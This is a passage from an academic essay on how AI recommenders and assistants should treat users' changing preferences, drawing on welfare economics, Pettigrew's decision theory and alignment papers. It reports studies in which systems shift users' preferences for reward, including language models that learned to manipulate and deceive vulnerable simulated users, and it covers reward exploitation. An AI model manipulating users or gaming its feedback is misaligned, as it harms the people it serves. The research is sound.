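A good account of S can improve predictions. Suppose a user who liked detailed answers now wants brief ones about tax law because she has learned a lot about it. A system that records a new taste for brevity will also give her brief answers about gardening, whereas one that models a constant wish to understand and growing knowledge of tax law will give her detailed ones.

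If everyone had the same tastes, the system could also learn from one person how another would respond. Carroll and colleagues sketch a similar procedure for learning how reward functions change. It groups people who are in the same cognitive state, learns one reward function for each group, and uses records of many people to estimate how they move between states. The procedure assumes that researchers can observe those states, but they are hard to observe, as consumption capital is.

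Assuming stable tastes can also help with evaluation, depending on what changed. Suppose Maya came to prefer cycling only because she got better at it. Then −10 for a clumsy ride and −7 for an easy one are scores on the same scale. Counting one trip a month, she lost 4.5 points over the six months of cycling compared with driving at the old parking price. She gains 1 point a month afterwards, so she is ahead within five months of the charge ending. Whether the charge benefited her then depends on whether the later gains outweigh the early losses. This raises a puzzle, because if Maya had foreseen all this and cared enough about the future, she would have started cycling without the charge.

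If her skill stayed the same and she grew fond of cycling, the formula for v is the same, but the two scores have no common scale. Rewriting her preferences as a fixed function hides the disagreement between her earlier and later selves without resolving it.

An AI system that maximises the sum of v over time is maximising real-time reward, so it still has an incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that even with θ in the state, the designers must decide whose evaluation counts.

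Their proof shows that an ordinary decision process can express any chosen objective. It makes the whole history part of the state and gives no reward until the last step, when the reward is whatever total score the designers have chosen for that history. This construction works equally well for initial, real-time and final reward, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. Asking what people would pay, as Becker and Murphy do with advertisements, doesn't settle the choice either, because the answer can depend on when they are asked. Bob would pay to avoid conspiracy theories before he sees them, but would pay to see more afterwards.

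### Terminal values

A related view in debates about AI alignment separates terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which she holds as means to something else. On this view, only instrumental values really change, so an AI system should find the terminal ones and serve those. If someone is glad that her political opinions will develop, proponents would say that those opinions were never terminal values and that she terminally values a certain way of developing them.

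This view is attractive in Bob's case because it could give an AI system a reason to side with the original Bob that the later Bob should accept too. Perhaps both Bobs want to believe what is true, and the conspiracy theories have only misled the later one about how to do so. Economists have a similar idea, the "discovered preference hypothesis", that people have stable preferences but need experience to find out what they are. On this hypothesis, Maya liked cycling all along without knowing it. Jacobs reports mixed experimental results and notes that nobody can falsify the hypothesis unless its supporters say how much experience is enough.

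The claim that terminal values are stable has the same weakness. If every value that changes counts as instrumental because it changed, terminal values are stable by definition, which doesn't show that people have any. Some of the view's defenders concede that real people are too incoherent to have immutable values and often can't tell terminal values from instrumental ones. Wanting to keep a value doesn't make it terminal either, since by that test Bob's devotion to conspiracy theories would be terminal once he had it.

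Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one "true reward function", and argue that an AI system could not learn it even if it existed. The system would have to correct for every bias in what people say and do, or consult them under ideal conditions. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient. In practice, the system will have estimates of a person's reward function that differ over time, and it will have to choose between them.

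The best reply, though, grants that the terminal values exist. Suppose Maya's deepest value is that her other values change in the right way. An AI system that serves this value has to know which changes are right, and whether a parking charge, an advertisement or its own suggestions should be allowed to cause them. It would face the same questions if we didn't assume her values were fixed.

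## The view that all of a person's successive preferences count

Someone who accepts that Maya's preferences really do change can hold that both the old and the new ones count, rather than choosing between them. Economists who take this view look for a single ranking that a person's changing preferences together support. Philosophers have proposed averaging the preferences of a person's successive selves.

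### A measure that changes with the thing measured

A policy that changes people's preferences also changes the measure by which welfare economists judge it. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists have clung to the assumption that preferences are fixed because they wanted to judge an economy only by the preferences of the people in it and saw no other way to do so.

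Even with only two options, a person who acts on each successive preference can end up where they started with less money. Suppose Omar lives in a city flat and longs for a cottage in the country. Once he has moved and got used to the cottage, he longs for the flat. He would pay $1,000 for either move. Each move is an improvement by the preferences he has at the time, but after ten moves he is back in the flat and $10,000 poorer.

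Some loops are harmless. A person who eats meat one night and fish the next also seems to want whatever she has just gone without, but she may simply have a steady taste for variety. Von Weizsäcker handles such cases by measuring consumption over periods long enough to contain the whole cycle. This method would help with Omar's case only if he enjoyed the alternation itself.

### When improvements can't go in a circle

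Von Weizsäcker's solution is to restrict how preferences change. Write ρ(x) for the preferences a person ends up with after living with x for long enough. Her preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if the following holds for any x and y:

if ρ(x) ranks y above x, then ρ(y) also ranks y above x.

For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still rather live in Paris after moving there. The term "adaptive preferences" is also used for the "sour grapes" of people who stop wanting what they can't have, but this condition is about valuing what one has. Fixed preferences always satisfy it. Omar's preferences violate it, and *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) calls preferences like his "anti-adaptive".

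In an improvement sequence, the person prefers each option to the previous one, according to the preferences that the previous one gave her. Theorem 1 states that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point. Von Weizsäcker uses an example with three options to show that the definition alone doesn't guarantee this.

| Option the person is used to | Her ranking, best first |
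|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

These preferences are adaptive, but she would happily go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A.

The theorem therefore needs three further conditions, which apply to quantities of goods:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the goods or in her preferences never reverses a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: whatever her preferences, she would rather have more of everything.
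- Regularity: with two goods, draw the curve of all combinations that she finds exactly as good as x, once for each of two sets of preferences. The two curves must either coincide or meet only at x.

With more than two goods, regularity also requires that if an improvement sequence runs from x through y to z, some blend of x and z could replace y. Von Weizsäcker's reason is that someone who resists change should not need a detour to get from x to z. These conditions are enough for a model in which preferences adjust completely after one period. For gradual adjustment, he also has to assume that getting used to something never makes a person value it less.

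The proof is long, but there is a shorter one if utility can be compared across different preferences. Assume that a person values a thing most highly once she is used to it. Moving from x to y raises her utility, because she prefers y, and getting used to y raises it again or leaves it unchanged. Her utility therefore rises with every move, so she can't end up where she began.

Theorem 2 applies when improvement sequences never loop back to their start, continuity and non-satiation hold, and a person's spending from a given budget settles into the same pattern whatever preferences she began with. Under these conditions, her preferences are adaptive, and there is a "quasi-utility function" V(x) that stays the same as her preferences change. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

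Whether real preferences are adaptive is an empirical question. Von Weizsäcker points to studies of consumer demand that find habit formation and, in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), adds that institutions could not be stable if preferences were not adaptive. Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* (2014), finds the hypothesis plausible in many settings but is not persuaded by this argument for it, because stability at most counts against anti-adaptive preferences and other theories of behaviour could also explain it.

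### Ranking two lives that each seem best

V can rank two options even when each seems best to whoever has it. A version of von Weizsäcker's two-good example shows how. Let Maya's utility from x films and y concerts a year be

u = −100 × (w/x + 1/y)

where w is the ratio of films to concerts she is used to. The more her habits favour films, the more films matter to her.

| What Maya is used to | 20 films, 5 concerts | 14 films, 10 concerts | 10 films, 20 concerts |
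|---|---|---|---|
| 20 films, 5 concerts | −40.0 | −38.6 | −45.0 |
| 14 films, 10 concerts | −27.0 | −20.0 | −19.0 |
| 10 films, 20 concerts | −22.5 | −13.6 | −10.0 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable. If Maya is used to 20 films and 5 concerts, she would refuse to switch to 10 films and 20 concerts, and if she is used to 10 films and 20 concerts, she would refuse to switch back. But she would switch from 20 films and 5 concerts to 14 films and 10 concerts, and once used to those, she would accept 10 films and 20 concerts.

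No path leads the other way. If she is used to x films and y concerts, she prefers x′ films and y′ concerts exactly when x/x′ + y/y′ is less than 2. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 have a product below 1, so x′y′ must be greater than xy. The product of films and concerts therefore rises at every step, and it serves as V. Its values for the three combinations are 100, 140 and 200.

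Von Weizsäcker relies on the Improvement Axiom to treat the end of such a path as better. Under this axiom, people would rather follow an improvement sequence than stay where they are, even knowing that their preferences will change, as long as they expect never to return to the start. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is the only place where he compares different preferences. He avoids using preferences about preferences because, if those were fixed, the theory would again rest on fixed preferences.

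Vanberg objects that the axiom is implausible for alcohol and tobacco. People grow to like them, as the theory predicts, but many would refuse to start if they could see the whole path. Von Weizsäcker's 2005 paper makes this objection harder to answer because it counts any change in spending as an improvement if it comes from changing tastes on a constant budget. Under that rule, spending a little more of the same income on alcohol every year counts as continual improvement.

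Vanberg also points out that the axiom concerns paths, whereas V ranks their endpoints. Maya would agree to reach 10 films and 20 concerts by way of 14 and 10, but she would refuse to jump there directly. If V shows that 10 and 20 is truly better for her, a planner could force the jump and claim to serve her interests, as a parent does when making a child practise the piano. If what matters is that people choose for themselves, nobody needs a single correct ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive.

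Von Weizsäcker's account of liberty does give a reason against coercion, since he holds that a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. He uses his theory mainly to defend markets. He argues that majorities tend to vote for what they are used to, whereas "preference entrepreneurs" can launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards. His 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that a society of free citizens must judge policies by individual preferences, and that adaptive preferences make this possible even though tastes change. It adds that findings on bounded rationality, which contradict fixed preferences, are consistent with adaptive ones.

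This answers the charge of coercion only if V never entitles anyone to overrule a refusal. In that case, V adds little when people can choose for themselves. It could still be useful when they can't, such as when a city has to pick one street layout for everybody.

### When someone else chooses the path

The theorems hold no matter who chooses the steps. If only Maya's own consumption changes her preferences, as the 2013 model assumes, a recommender could not lead her in a circle and keep reporting improvements. But a system that talks to Maya could persuade her to want concerts and later to want films again, which would put her in Omar's position. The 2024 book extends the theory to influences between people, in a chapter that treats imitation as a case of adaptive preferences and discusses advertising. Even if imitation is adaptive, deliberate persuasion need not be, because the persuader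 can choose which preferences to encourage.

Theorem 2 assumes that long-run spending doesn't depend on where a person's preferences started. If it does depend on the starting point, von Weizsäcker thinks consumers will very likely settle on something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best overall. A system that controls the early steps could then determine which of these outcomes a user reaches.

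The example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how much the theory's ranking depends on which steps are available. Both of his selves prefer what they have, so his preferences are adaptive. With only two options, no improvement sequence connects them, and the theory doesn't rank them. But if we add a series of videos, each slightly more conspiratorial than the last and slightly more appealing to anyone used to the last, and these meet the conditions of the theorems, then V ranks conspiracy theories above Bob's original viewing. Bob would have accepted every step, but I doubt this makes the final step good for him.

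Von Weizsäcker defines improvement by comparing the present with the recent past, never with the future, partly because people can't fully anticipate how their tastes will change. That reason doesn't justify ignoring Bob's future tastes when a recommender can predict how a series of small steps will change them.

### Averaging a person's selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looks for a rule that considers the future directly. He came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His proposal is that a person should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values, and decide by a weighted average:

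U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here s is a course her life could take, Uᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i in that life assigns to it, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The probabilities come from her present beliefs alone, because all her selves want accurate beliefs and her present beliefs should already take account of what she expects to learn. But her selves can want different things, so each self's utilities count.

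Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joined the police, her values would change to suit the job and she would value police work at 10. If she chose conservation, she would still value it at 5. If we ignore her past selves, we can give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α.

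| Weight on present self (α) | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 |

She should join the police if α is below 5/7, about 0.71, and choose conservation if it is above.

The rule also stops Omar's loop. Suppose that while he lives in the flat, he gives it 4 and the cottage 5, but once he is used to the cottage, he gives it only 2. With equal weights, staying scores (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and moving scores (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, so he stays. Each future self judges only the life it has, so it doesn't matter that Omar would later envy the life he had given up. Pettigrew discusses a similar case of a writer who will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel. He compares it to Krister Bykvist's example of someone contemplating marriage, and he considers Bykvist's 2006 paper, *Prudence for Changing Selves*, the earlier work closest to his own.

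All of this requires a common scale for the selves' utilities. The gambles a person would accept show how much more she wants one thing than another, but they don't fix the units. If the 10 that Aneri's future self assigns is really a 5 on her present scale, conservation scores higher whenever her present self has any weight. Pettigrew concludes that the standard methods for comparing utility between people fail for a single person's selves, but that a closely related method works.

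The result can also depend on how finely a person describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, he is considering adopting a girl who may be an introvert or an extrovert, and his values will change as he learns which. If he treats becoming her parent as one outcome, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he treats parenting an introvert and parenting an extrovert as separate outcomes, adopting scores 0. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which would be hard for a person or an AI system to do.

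### Choosing whom to become

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) uses an average similar to the one in Pettigrew's rule, but to explain how people choose rather than to recommend how they should. In this theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait called "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight a person gives to her current worldview relative to the one she expects to have.

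In the simple case that Bernheim and colleagues analyse in their online appendix, a worldview is a number a between 0 and 1, and a person chooses her next worldview a′ to maximise

(1 − λ)·U(a′, z(a′)) + λ·U(a, z(a′))

where z(a′) is the action she will take once she holds a′, and λ is the weight on her current worldview. Let a measure how much a woman values achievement over leisure. She scores a demanding job at 10a and a part-time job at 8(1 − a). At present a is 0.4, so the demanding job scores 4 and the part-time job 4.8.

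With λ at 0.5, devoting herself to achievement and taking the demanding job scores 7, while devoting herself to leisure and working part time scores 6.4. She takes the job she currently likes less because she can become someone who loves it. With λ at 0.8, the scores fall to 5.2 and 5.44, so she works part time. In both cases, she does best by moving all the way to 1 or 0. Bernheim and colleagues prove that one of these extremes is always best in their simple case, except at one starting point, where the two tie.

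### The problem of satisfied selves

If people sometimes make themselves easier to satisfy, an AI system that counts their future selves can also make them easier to satisfy. In Bob's case, if the system gives weight α to his original self and 1 − α to his later self, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100α + 100(1 − α) and leaving him alone scores 10. Showing him the theories therefore scores higher whenever α is below 0.45. The same threshold applies to Diana and her exercise, so the system must treat the two cases alike unless it gives her selves different weights from Bob's.

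Pettigrew discusses this problem himself and calls it the "Stoic Objection". Suppose you live in an oppressive society and give equal weight to your past, present and future selves. If you campaign for reform, all three selves would score the result at 4. You could instead learn to approve of the oppression. Your past and present selves would each score that at 2, but if your future self would score it above 8, then under the rule you should learn to approve.

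Giving no weight to selves with monstrous values would deal with that case, but not with people who merely sell out by trading their values for ones that are easier to satisfy. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving a self less weight the further its relevant values are from your present ones. He finds support in Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who arranges to give his future estates to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, the nobleman makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the gift, even if he later asks her to. Parfit thinks she should refuse when he does ask, because in an ethically important sense the older man is not the person she made the promise to.

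The suggestion works only if the weight falls quickly enough. Aneri should join the police if the weight on her future self is more than 2/(k − 3), where k is the score that self gives to police work. At k = 10 the threshold is about 29%, and at k = 100 it is about 2%. Pettigrew expects the shrinking weight to balance the growing utility, but whether it does depends on the formula for measuring distance. If the weight fell more slowly than the threshold, a system could still justify the change in preferences by making the future self happy enough.

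It is also questionable to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. Pettigrew's Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later want to keep the money, and this rule favours his present wish to give. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the case. Fernanda now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits but will later want to give it away, and the same rule favours the portraits. Burri thinks it would be reasonable to give more weight to the morally better preferences. Pettigrew's framework allows this because rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, but that also means the framework offers limited guidance on how to set them.

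Gradual change is a further difficulty. If a system shifts Bob's values slightly each week and measures distance from his current values each time, the penalty never becomes large. Measuring from his original values would prevent this, but it would bring back the lock-in that comes with serving a person's initial preferences. Pettigrew accepts that people whose preferences switch are open to exploitation and argues that this doesn't make them irrational. He may be right, but that doesn't protect Bob from a system that both causes the switch and profits from it.

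Asking people afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. The same worry applies to the approval that preference entrepreneurs win for their products.

Designers could also penalise the strategy directly. Simon Goldstein applies Pettigrew's framework to AI systems that can change their own goals, and suggests penalising "utility sweetening", in which a system adopts goals because they are easy to satisfy. The penalty could be extended to systems that sweeten a user's preferences. But Diana's trainer also makes her more satisfied by changing what she wants, and the parking charge that led Maya to enjoy cycling had the same effect on her. Penalising satisfaction that the system itself produced would require estimating what the person would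 have come to want without the system.

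## The view that AI should leave preferences uninfluenced

That estimate is central to the view that AI should let people's preferences develop as they would have anyway. Defenders of this view argue that nobody can reliably rank the preferences a person might come to have, so a system should not be rewarded for causing any of them. They don't have to claim that natural changes are always good or that changes caused by AI are always bad. Bob's recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist because believers gave it higher scores, regardless of whether believing was good for him.

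Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this argument with the idea of "delicate state", meaning parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by acting on them deliberately. Political beliefs may be an example. There may be no defensible way to rank them, and even if there were, it might be wrong for a company to build that ranking into a product. Rewards are easy to specify for other things a recommender affects, such as its bandwidth use. Farquhar and colleagues would base the system's reward on those and remove any incentive to control the delicate state. They compare this to asking judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

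The incentive has produced manipulation in experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

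### Influence and the incentive to influence

In their 2024 paper on DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues extend their definition of influence to incentives. Write P₀ for the probability distribution over a person's preference paths under the null policy, which always takes the null action, and P(π) for the distribution under policy π. An objective creates an influence incentive if

P(π*) ≠ P₀ for every policy π* that is optimal under the objective.

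If at least one of the best policies does not influence people's preferences, the system has no incentive to influence them, because it can do equally well without doing so.

This definition applies whether or not the system gains anything from the influence. Suppose engineers reward a system only for acting unpredictably. Changing its users' preferences doesn't increase its reward, but if its random actions happen to shift them, the objective still creates an influence incentive. Farquhar and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which the incentive exists only if the system's actions can affect its reward through the person's preferences. The natural remedy under the broad definition is to penalize the system for any departure from P₀, whereas under the narrow one it is enough to stop the system from counting rewards it gets by changing preferences.

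### Penalising departures from a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues worked out a penalty that engineers could apply before releasing a new recommender (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022).

Engineers start from the logs of an existing recommender system, which record the slate of items each user saw and the item she picked. The logs don't contain her preferences, so engineers assume a version of the Boltzmann model, in which users tend to pick what they value more. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates her preferences at the next step. Engineers train the network so that its estimates, combined with the choice model, make the recorded picks likely. The trained network implicitly models how preferences change in response to what users see and choose.

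Next, they simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender produces a slate, and the choice model picks an item from it. The slate and the pick join the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Many such runs show how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

Engineers need a baseline to compare this with. Carroll and colleagues propose listing "safe shifts", which are paths of preferences that the designers are willing to trust, and they try two. The first keeps the user's preferences as they were at the start. The second is the path her preferences would ideally take if she could see and digest all available content, with no recommender selecting it for her. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they approximate her with someone who sees random slates of content.

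The distance from a safe path is

D = Σ E[u(x(t); θ(t)) − u(x(t); θ_safe(t))]

where x(t) is the item the user picks under the new recommender, θ(t) is her preferences by then, and θ_safe(t) is her preferences on the safe path. If she values a pick at 8 and would have valued it at 1 on the safe path, that step adds 7. To discourage such gaps, engineers train the recommender to maximise three scores for each pick, one from the user's current preferences and one from each of the two safe paths.

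The test used simulated users whose preferences were represented as directions on a circle. Users started near 130° and changed their preferences according to an adaptation of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen worldviews. Their choices were more predictable near 80° and most predictable near 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions. The table shows average total scores for recommenders trained and tested on the true preference dynamics. Myopic recommenders consider only the next step, while long-horizon ones use reinforcement learning to plan further ahead.

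| Preferences used to score the picks | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Those she started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had with random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The top row measures ordinary engagement, and the long-horizon recommender without a penalty does best on it. But its users' picks were worth about zero when judged by the preferences they started with, and their value was negative when judged by the preferences they would have had with random slates. The recommender had shifted most users' preferences to the same part of the circle. Adding the penalty raised its total from 6.33 to 16.05.

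That increase is to be expected, because the penalised recommender trained on the same three scores that make up the total. The result shows that a penalty can steer a recommender, but not that the total measures what is good for users. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, large enough for any company to notice. The penalised recommender's picks also scored higher by users' starting preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which is a mild form of reward lock-in.

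A company would not know the true dynamics. When the long-horizon recommenders were trained on the learned model instead, their totals under the true dynamics were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised total at 7.17, more than double the true figure. So the method could help a company choose between recommenders, but its estimates were too high to certify that one of them is safe.

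This was early simulation work. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about much more than the next slate of recommendations. Later research has often relied on models too. For example, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) calculates how far users' opinions drift under different recommendation policies.

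Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, set up a simulation with real film data and penalised a specific harm instead of distance from a natural path. Their recommender never suggests harmful films, which they identified from IMDb's parental guidelines, but users can find them elsewhere. Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes were fixed, adding a penalty for harm would change nothing, because the best way to keep users away from harmful films would be to show them whatever they are most likely to click on, as an ordinary recommender already does. The penalty can matter when each pick pulls a user's tastes towards it. Recommenders that allowed for this pull did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. This approach needs no natural baseline, but someone has to decide what counts as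 harmful, and the main attraction of leaving preferences alone was that it avoided such decisions.

### Removing the motive

Farquhar and colleagues don't penalise influence at all. Under their path-specific objective, the system chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, θ(ā))]

where U is total reward, ā is a default action, and θ(ā) is the preferences the person would have had after the default. The system gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing her preferences.

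They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. A recommender could behave the same way. If its default assumes that Bob's preferences stay as they are now, it gains nothing by making him a conspiracy theorist, but if someone else does so, it will serve him conspiracy theories.

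Designers have to choose the default. They can simulate a policy they trust, assume a rule for how preferences drift, or freeze preferences at their current values. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Each slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

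Removing the motive to change preferences is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but would survive being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But the content a user finds most interesting might also radicalise her, in which case a recommender with no incentive to change her politics would do so just by showing her what she likes.

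To evaluate a plan with more than one step, engineers also need to know what would happen if the rest of the world responded to one action while the person's preferences responded to another. They can't create this situation in an experiment, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### How far ahead the system plans

A simpler proposal is to make the system myopic, so that it maximises only the reward for the present step:

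E[R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); θ(t))]

Carroll and colleagues (2024) show that the length of a recommender's planning horizon has three effects, so it is only partly true that a recommender that ignores future reward has no incentive to influence its users' future preferences.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained with a five-step horizon can't learn a ten-step plan. It also gives influence more time to increase reward, as in Bob's case under real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back once she has changed. They prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive at long enough horizons if her average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be before.

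But a longer horizon can also let a recommender account for later losses that it would otherwise miss. Suppose an honest article earns it 5 points and clickbait earns 7, but clickbait leaves the user so disillusioned that every later article earns only 2. A recommender that plans one article ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans two ahead chooses the honest article. This is because two honest articles would earn 10 points, and clickbait now would bring the total to only 7 + 2 = 9. If the recommender plans again after each article, it will keep choosing honest ones. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

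These effects can conflict within one product. A company that lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait may enable the system to learn how to make users addicted. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones. In the 2022 simulations, even the myopic recommender pushed users towards the same part of the circle as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

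It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic, because regular retraining can make a one-step recommender behave like a long-range planner. *MONA* (2025) addresses systems that exploit flaws in their reward over several steps. It keeps the optimisation short-term but adds an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The system can then take useful long-term actions without learning long-term strategies of its own. Applying this to preferences would require the overseer to judge which changes improve a person's prospects, which would move the difficult decision from the system to the overseer.

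### Three stricter objectives

Carroll and colleagues (2024) also examine three objectives that use the null policy directly. In the table, R(t; θ) is the reward for step t under preferences θ.

| Objective | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Maximises E[Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θ(t) = θ) · R(t; θ)] | Can still push people into lives they hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximises E[Σₜ R(t; θ(t))] using only policies with P(π) = P₀ | Often permits only inaction |
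| ParetoUD | Picks a policy that every θ rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | Any possible θ can veto an action |

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system, so the system gets no reward for changing her preferences. Unlike initial reward, it lets her outgrow her old preferences. Carroll and colleagues consider it the closest match to both of the 2022 proposals, the penalty for recommenders and the path-specific objective. But it fails the would-be poet just as initial reward does. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so the system judges every step by it and pushes him into poetry. His later hatred of that life doesn't count, because he would never have felt it without the system, so the objective gives the system no reason to avoid causing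 it.

Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by forbidding the change. The system serves the person's actual preferences at each step, but only through policies that let those preferences develop exactly as they otherwise would have. This protects both the poet and Bob, but the rule also forbids even small effects. If Maya's route planner shows her a pleasant bike path and this makes her even slightly more likely to take to cycling, the rule forbids the suggestion, however much time it would save her.

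ParetoUD permits some influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which a policy has if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system could encourage either career, and Taylor would come to prefer whichever one it chose. Taylor's undecided self, cook self and teacher self disagree about which is best, but all three think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. The three selves' scores don't need a common scale, because the test compares each self's score for the policy only with that self's score for inaction. The idea generalises Pettigrew's test for nudges, on which people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

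The weakness of ParetoUD is that any θ the system could bring about can block an action, including a θ that no decent system would create. Suppose the system could show Bob a science documentary. He rates this at 12, compared with 10 for being left alone. If he were a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the documentary at −110 and being left alone at −100. ParetoUD therefore rules out the documentary, even though Bob is not a conspiracy theorist and would become one only if the system made him one.

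### The baseline for a system with a billion users

Each of these three objectives depends on knowing what would have happened without the system. In Bob's case this is simple, because the model includes an action called "leave him alone". It is much harder for a social media feed. Researchers most often compare the feed with one in reverse chronological order, but they have also used other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. The feed's estimated influence can differ depending on which comparison they use.

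Random recommendations are an especially doubtful stand-in for no influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, sometimes even when they are random. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) finds the reasoning behind the 2022 penalty promising but its random baseline "lacking". For a chatbot, it is unclear what would count as a null action. If someone asks it whether to leave her job, it could affect what she wants whether it stays silent, refuses or answers plainly.

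Influence is also harder to measure when a system is widely used. A company could move a random tenth of its users to a chronological feed and compare their views with everyone else's. This would measure part of the feed's effect, but those users would still talk to friends, read newspapers and hear politicians who had all adapted to the main feed. The definition calls for a comparison with a world in which nobody had the feed. Tomašev and colleagues can simulate such a world, but nobody can create one for a billion people. If someone has used a system since childhood, the person she would otherwise have become is also too remote to serve as a standard.

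Carroll and colleagues reply that the null policy is still useful for analysing systems' incentives, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where the null policy is especially hard to define. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it doesn't tell a company which baseline to use. The 2022 paper is more practical because it treats a large departure from a safe path as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. A company could check a new feed against several baselines. If the feed looks manipulative against all of them, the company has good reason to investigate even without knowing which baseline is right.

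### The cost of doing nothing

Even with a perfect baseline, these rules often permit only inaction. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper works out the best policy under each objective in five examples. Inaction is best in all five under constrained real-time reward and in four under ParetoUD, if ordinary news counts as the null action in the clickbait case. For example, Diana's trainer has to leave her on the sofa, because nudging her would change her preferences, and her tired self objects to that.

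Part of this result comes from how small the examples are. Most of them give the system only two actions, one of which changes the person, so a rule against changing her leaves only the other. A real recommender has thousands of possible slates, and some may serve a user much better than the default without moving her preferences. But it also affects its users in many more ways, and an exact ban on influence would rule out nearly all of those slates too. A usable rule needs some tolerance. Kanwal and Tran propose "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences.

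The ban excludes some influence that users seek, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly in order to change. Ashton and Franklin argue that both 2022 proposals overlook users who welcome a shift in their preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually introduced him to mushroom dishes would influence him in a way he wants, but no causal diagram could distinguish this from manipulation.

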